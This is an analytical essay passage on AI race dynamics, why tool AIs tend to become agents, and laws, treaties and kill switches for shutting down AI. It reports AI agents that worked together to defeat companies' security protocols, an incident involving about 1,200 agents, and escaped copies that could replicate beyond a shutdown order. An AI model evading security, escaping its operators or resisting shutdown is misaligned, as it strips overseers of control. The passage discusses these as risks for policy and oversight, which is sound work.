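How far this goes depends on enmity (*e*), Armstrong and his co-authors' term for how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the leader's safety is *s*, the rival can win only by going just below *s* − 0.2, which is also roughly its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore keeps undercutting the leader until *s* falls to 0.2/*e*. In general, when the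 teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety ends up as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent at an enmity of 1 and 60 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. If the enmity is 0.2 or less, the same lead is enough for the leader to take full safety precautions.

The stronger team wins in every one of these cases, so cutting corners changes only the risk. Both teams would gain from an agreement to be completely safe. At an enmity of 0.5, racing is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the rival, while complete safety on both sides would be worth 1 and 0.5. But once the leader has committed to complete safety, the rival can secretly lower its own safety to just below 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

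### More teams and more information

The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to teams with an enmity of 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is 10, capability matters much more than cutting corners, and the difference is smaller when the maximum is 2.

| What each team knows | Maximum 2, two teams | Maximum 2, five teams | Maximum 10, two teams | Maximum 10, five teams |
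|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the chance of disaster. The exception is in the middle row, where each team knows only its own capability and takes risks only if it is weak. When skill matters a lot, the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

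Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams do know their own capability, whether also knowing their rivals' makes the race safer depends on how hostile they are. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, two teams have a 42 per cent chance of disaster if they know each other's capabilities and 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

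Some people want AI companies to publish more about their progress, but a company that learns its rival is just behind has a reason to hurry. Still, checking an agreement requires information, and companies can report it to a regulator or an auditor without telling their rivals.

The model has no regulator, and a commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested adding one. The same commenter pointed out that teams may need some safety to be effective. I think this is the most important gap in the model. An AI that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, so at low levels of safety, extra precautions might raise a team's score. The model fits precautions against rare catastrophes much better, because customers may never notice whether a company took them.

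Real companies have behaved in both ways. In a 2025 policy brief, GovAI researchers observed that AI companies increasingly judge a model by how much risk it adds relative to some baseline. If the baseline is what competitors have already released, one careless release makes the next easier to justify, much as in the race. But in *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) reports that several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a slowdown. Their support is a good sign about enmity, but endorsing a slowdown is easier than maintaining a pause after a rival's next release.

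### Why useful tools tend to become agents

Competition also affects what kind of AI companies build. Karnofsky's tools and Bengio's Scientist AI are safe partly because people make the decisions, so they protect us only if people are willing to keep making those decisions. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that an AI limited to computing answers will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than one that acts for itself.

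A simple example illustrates the economic part of the argument. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and the AI needs two seconds for each. Working alone, the AI finishes in under two minutes. If a person spends a minute approving every step, the job takes about 52 minutes. With a faster AI, approval slows the job by a larger factor, because the person still needs a minute per step.

Branwen also claims that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide what to look up, which experiment to try and when to stop thinking, and it can learn from the results, whereas a tool has to work with whatever somebody gives it.

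*Tools want to become agents* contains a shorter argument. Suppose you ask a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources you control. The AI itself is one of those resources, and possibly the most capable, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. Both arguments depend on what people want and, despite the titles, don't require the tool to want anything.

The consumer agents of 2026 are a fair test of the economic claim. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, for its more expensive subscriptions in September and extended them to 20-dollar subscribers in December. They can browse, send email and buy things on their own initiative, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). Meta's chief executive said that its rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks (*Meta puts Muse agent at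 heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026). Companies are competing to remove the approval step, and customers are accepting the change. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the same explanation, that agents make business sense and users want them.

These products are weaker evidence about whether acting makes a system more intelligent. Much of a language model's ability still comes from pretraining, when it takes no actions in the world. But reinforcement learning has added a great deal, so Branwen may be partly right here too.

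Dots also show that an agent can have limits, since they can use only the accounts that a user connects. The pressure to widen such permissions varies a lot with how much waiting for approval slows the work. A drug company's competitors gain little by skipping a one-day wait when the laboratory test takes weeks, but the same wait could make fast digital work take many times longer. AI research is mostly fast digital work, so the competitive pressure to skip human approval is strongest in the field where an intelligence explosion would begin.

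### Limits by law and treaty

If a company would lose ground to competitors by keeping a limit, a government can try to impose the limit on all of them. The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) to do this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from training a very large model unless they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over 100 million dollars to train. Developers would also have had to write down the conditions under which they would shut a model down. The Attorney General could have sued developers who broke the rules, but the decision to shut a model down would have rested mainly with the developer.

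In September 2026 Governor Newsom returned to the idea. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The order asked state agencies for recommendations. It didn't require a kill switch, as CBS News explained in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), though many people called it a kill-switch order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the former White House science official Alondra Nelson.

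Their recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go well beyond the vetoed bill. State officials could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, and companies would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident.

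The advisers also considered who would audit the companies. A METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they keep getting work. The report suggests that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, wants to give the state "real shutdown authority".

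In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, temporarily halt advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursors are hard to define because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and the law has to stop developers before it does. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Reason objects that the definition would cover existing systems. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement his priority for the next Congress.

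According to Kuang, President Trump in September called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy" and wanted to speed up because of competition with China. Yet that same month, Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any, and the Chinese account called for lasting human control of AI. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) compares these accounts in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary also described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) found no mention of it in any written statement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control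 of military SI*.

| Attempt | What it restricts | Who enforces it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Training a very large model without a way to shut it down | California's Attorney General, through the courts | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's new recommendations | Running a model after a state shutdown order, and using AI to design AI beyond a cap | State officials | No law yet |
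| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, its listed precursors and, for a time, advanced development | Presumably the new federal department | Introduced, not passed |
| US–China talks | Nothing specific so far | Nobody | Dialogue and incident channel announced |

California can do more than most states because, according to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. But it has no authority over a laboratory in Beijing, and no one enforces the only measure in the table that involves China.

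### What an off switch would have to reach

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model and all copies "controlled by a developer". That was sensible, because no company can promise to stop a copy it doesn't control, but it left out the most worrying cases. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run it, so turning off the developer's servers wouldn't stop a copy that a customer had downloaded, a thief had stolen or an escaped system had set up elsewhere.

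In GovAI's September paper on an intelligence explosion, Alan Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form lasting networks outside their operators' infrastructure. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. If a future shutdown order stopped 99 per cent of that many copies, 12 would remain. If those 12 could find enough computing power to double their number every week, there would be more than 1,200 again after seven weeks. Such an order would therefore gain some time, but officials couldn't be sure how much unless they knew how many copies had existed.

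Hardware makes the problem easier for now. The most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they can run in relatively few places, which data centre operators could search. This protection weakens as more efficient software reduces the number of chips needed for the same ability. GovAI's paper also cites an estimate that models anyone can download lag the best private models by about four months. If that lag holds, even a perfect off switch at every leading company would cover a given level of ability for only a few months before it appeared in downloadable models that nobody could recall.

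Even when officials can reach every copy of a model, they may hesitate to shut it down. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If hospitals and power companies come to depend on a model, turning it off could itself be an emergency. The evidence of danger will also often be ambiguous, as it was before the Hugging Face breach. Shutdown drills and working backup systems would make it easier to turn a model off, though a drill can test only the copies people know about.

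Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, raised the possibility that a kill switch isn't technically feasible. According to the Ukrainian report *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»* (ZN.ua), Geoffrey Hinton thinks a switch won't work in the long run and that we will need AI that loves us more than itself. Safety would then depend again on the machine's goals. In the shorter run, a switch is most likely to work before release, while the system is still on machines whose owners know what is running on them.

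### The advice of Chan and colleagues

Several of the paper's proposals apply at that early stage. Its authors include senior scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the proposals would restrict, and according to Stan they wrote in a personal capacity. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) notes that they accept an explosion is far from certain. But they argue that ordinary policymaking would be too slow if one began, so governments should prepare the tools now.

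The most ambitious tool is a speed limit on how much AI capabilities may grow in a given period. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has recently been growing about sixteenfold a year. A limit of one doubling every six months would reduce that to fourfold. If the limit applied to every company, the leader could keep its lead without cutting back on safety, much as in the race model when both teams keep their promises.

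Choosing what a capability limit should measure is difficult. OpenAI's loss curve bent sharply in 2026 but broader capability scores did not, so the company could have broken a limit on one measure while complying with a limit on the other. Developers also learn what a model can do only after training it. A regulator might have to limit inputs instead, such as the computing power a company uses for automated research. California's advisers want companies to disclose that figure. But a limit on computing power would have to tighten over time, because better software allows more research on the same machines.

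Chan and colleagues also want governments to require isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, for certain tests and uses of AI that does AI research. This is probably their most practical proposal, because a single country can require it and a company gets some of the benefit even if its rivals ignore the rule, since isolation also makes its models harder to steal. The failures of 2026 show that companies can believe they have isolated a system when they haven't, so an independent party would have to test the isolation.

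They want governments, companies and data centre operators to develop ways to pause specific research workloads, a narrower shutdown proposal than a switch for every copy of a model. This avoids much of the difficulty of shutting down distributed systems, because the research takes place in a known building and pausing it doesn't disrupt services such as hospitals. However, it wouldn't stop a copy that had already escaped.

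All these powers could be abused. Chan and his co-authors give the example of a government that slows every company except the one it favours. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but an emergency power has to work faster than a court, so some of this risk would remain.

### Checking that others comply

A speed limit in one country would leave its companies worried about rivals abroad. The paper therefore proposes that governments develop verification tools before they negotiate, so that countries could agree to slow down "without fear of falling behind". Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily by its size and power supply, but it is much harder to tell what its chips are doing. Counting chips wouldn't be enough, because a software explosion would need no new ones. Inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary customer use without learning the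 companies' secrets.

The two-team example shows how good the inspections would have to be. The rival gets 0.5 if it keeps the agreement and almost 0.8 if it cheats successfully. If the only consequence of being caught is having to comply again, the rival has nothing to lose by cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must be at least 0.3 to deter it. If they catch only a quarter, it must be at least 0.9. Better inspection can therefore make up for weaker penalties, which matters between nuclear powers because neither can easily punish the other.

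| Measure | Does it need international agreement? | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated research environments | No | Independent testers find no unapproved connections, including in tests the company didn't expect |
| Pausing research workloads | No, except for data centres abroad | Unannounced drills stop every listed workload within a set time |
| Faster incident reports and independent audits | No, though sharing reports would help | Auditors find few serious incidents that companies failed to report |
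| Speed limit or cap on self-improvement | Yes, if it is to last against foreign competition | Several different measures slow down, including for unreleased models, with no jump when the limit ends |
| Verification | Yes, for inspections abroad | Inspectors find most of the violations that a cooperating company has hidden as a test |

Governments could run the test in the last row without a treaty. A company would hide a few forbidden research runs among thousands of permitted ones and let inspectors look for them. Negotiators would then learn what share of the forbidden runs the inspectors caught and how many permitted ones they wrongly flagged.

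The US–China incident channel is an easier way to test whether the two governments are serious. Either could use it to report an incident at one of its own laboratories that the other didn't already know about.
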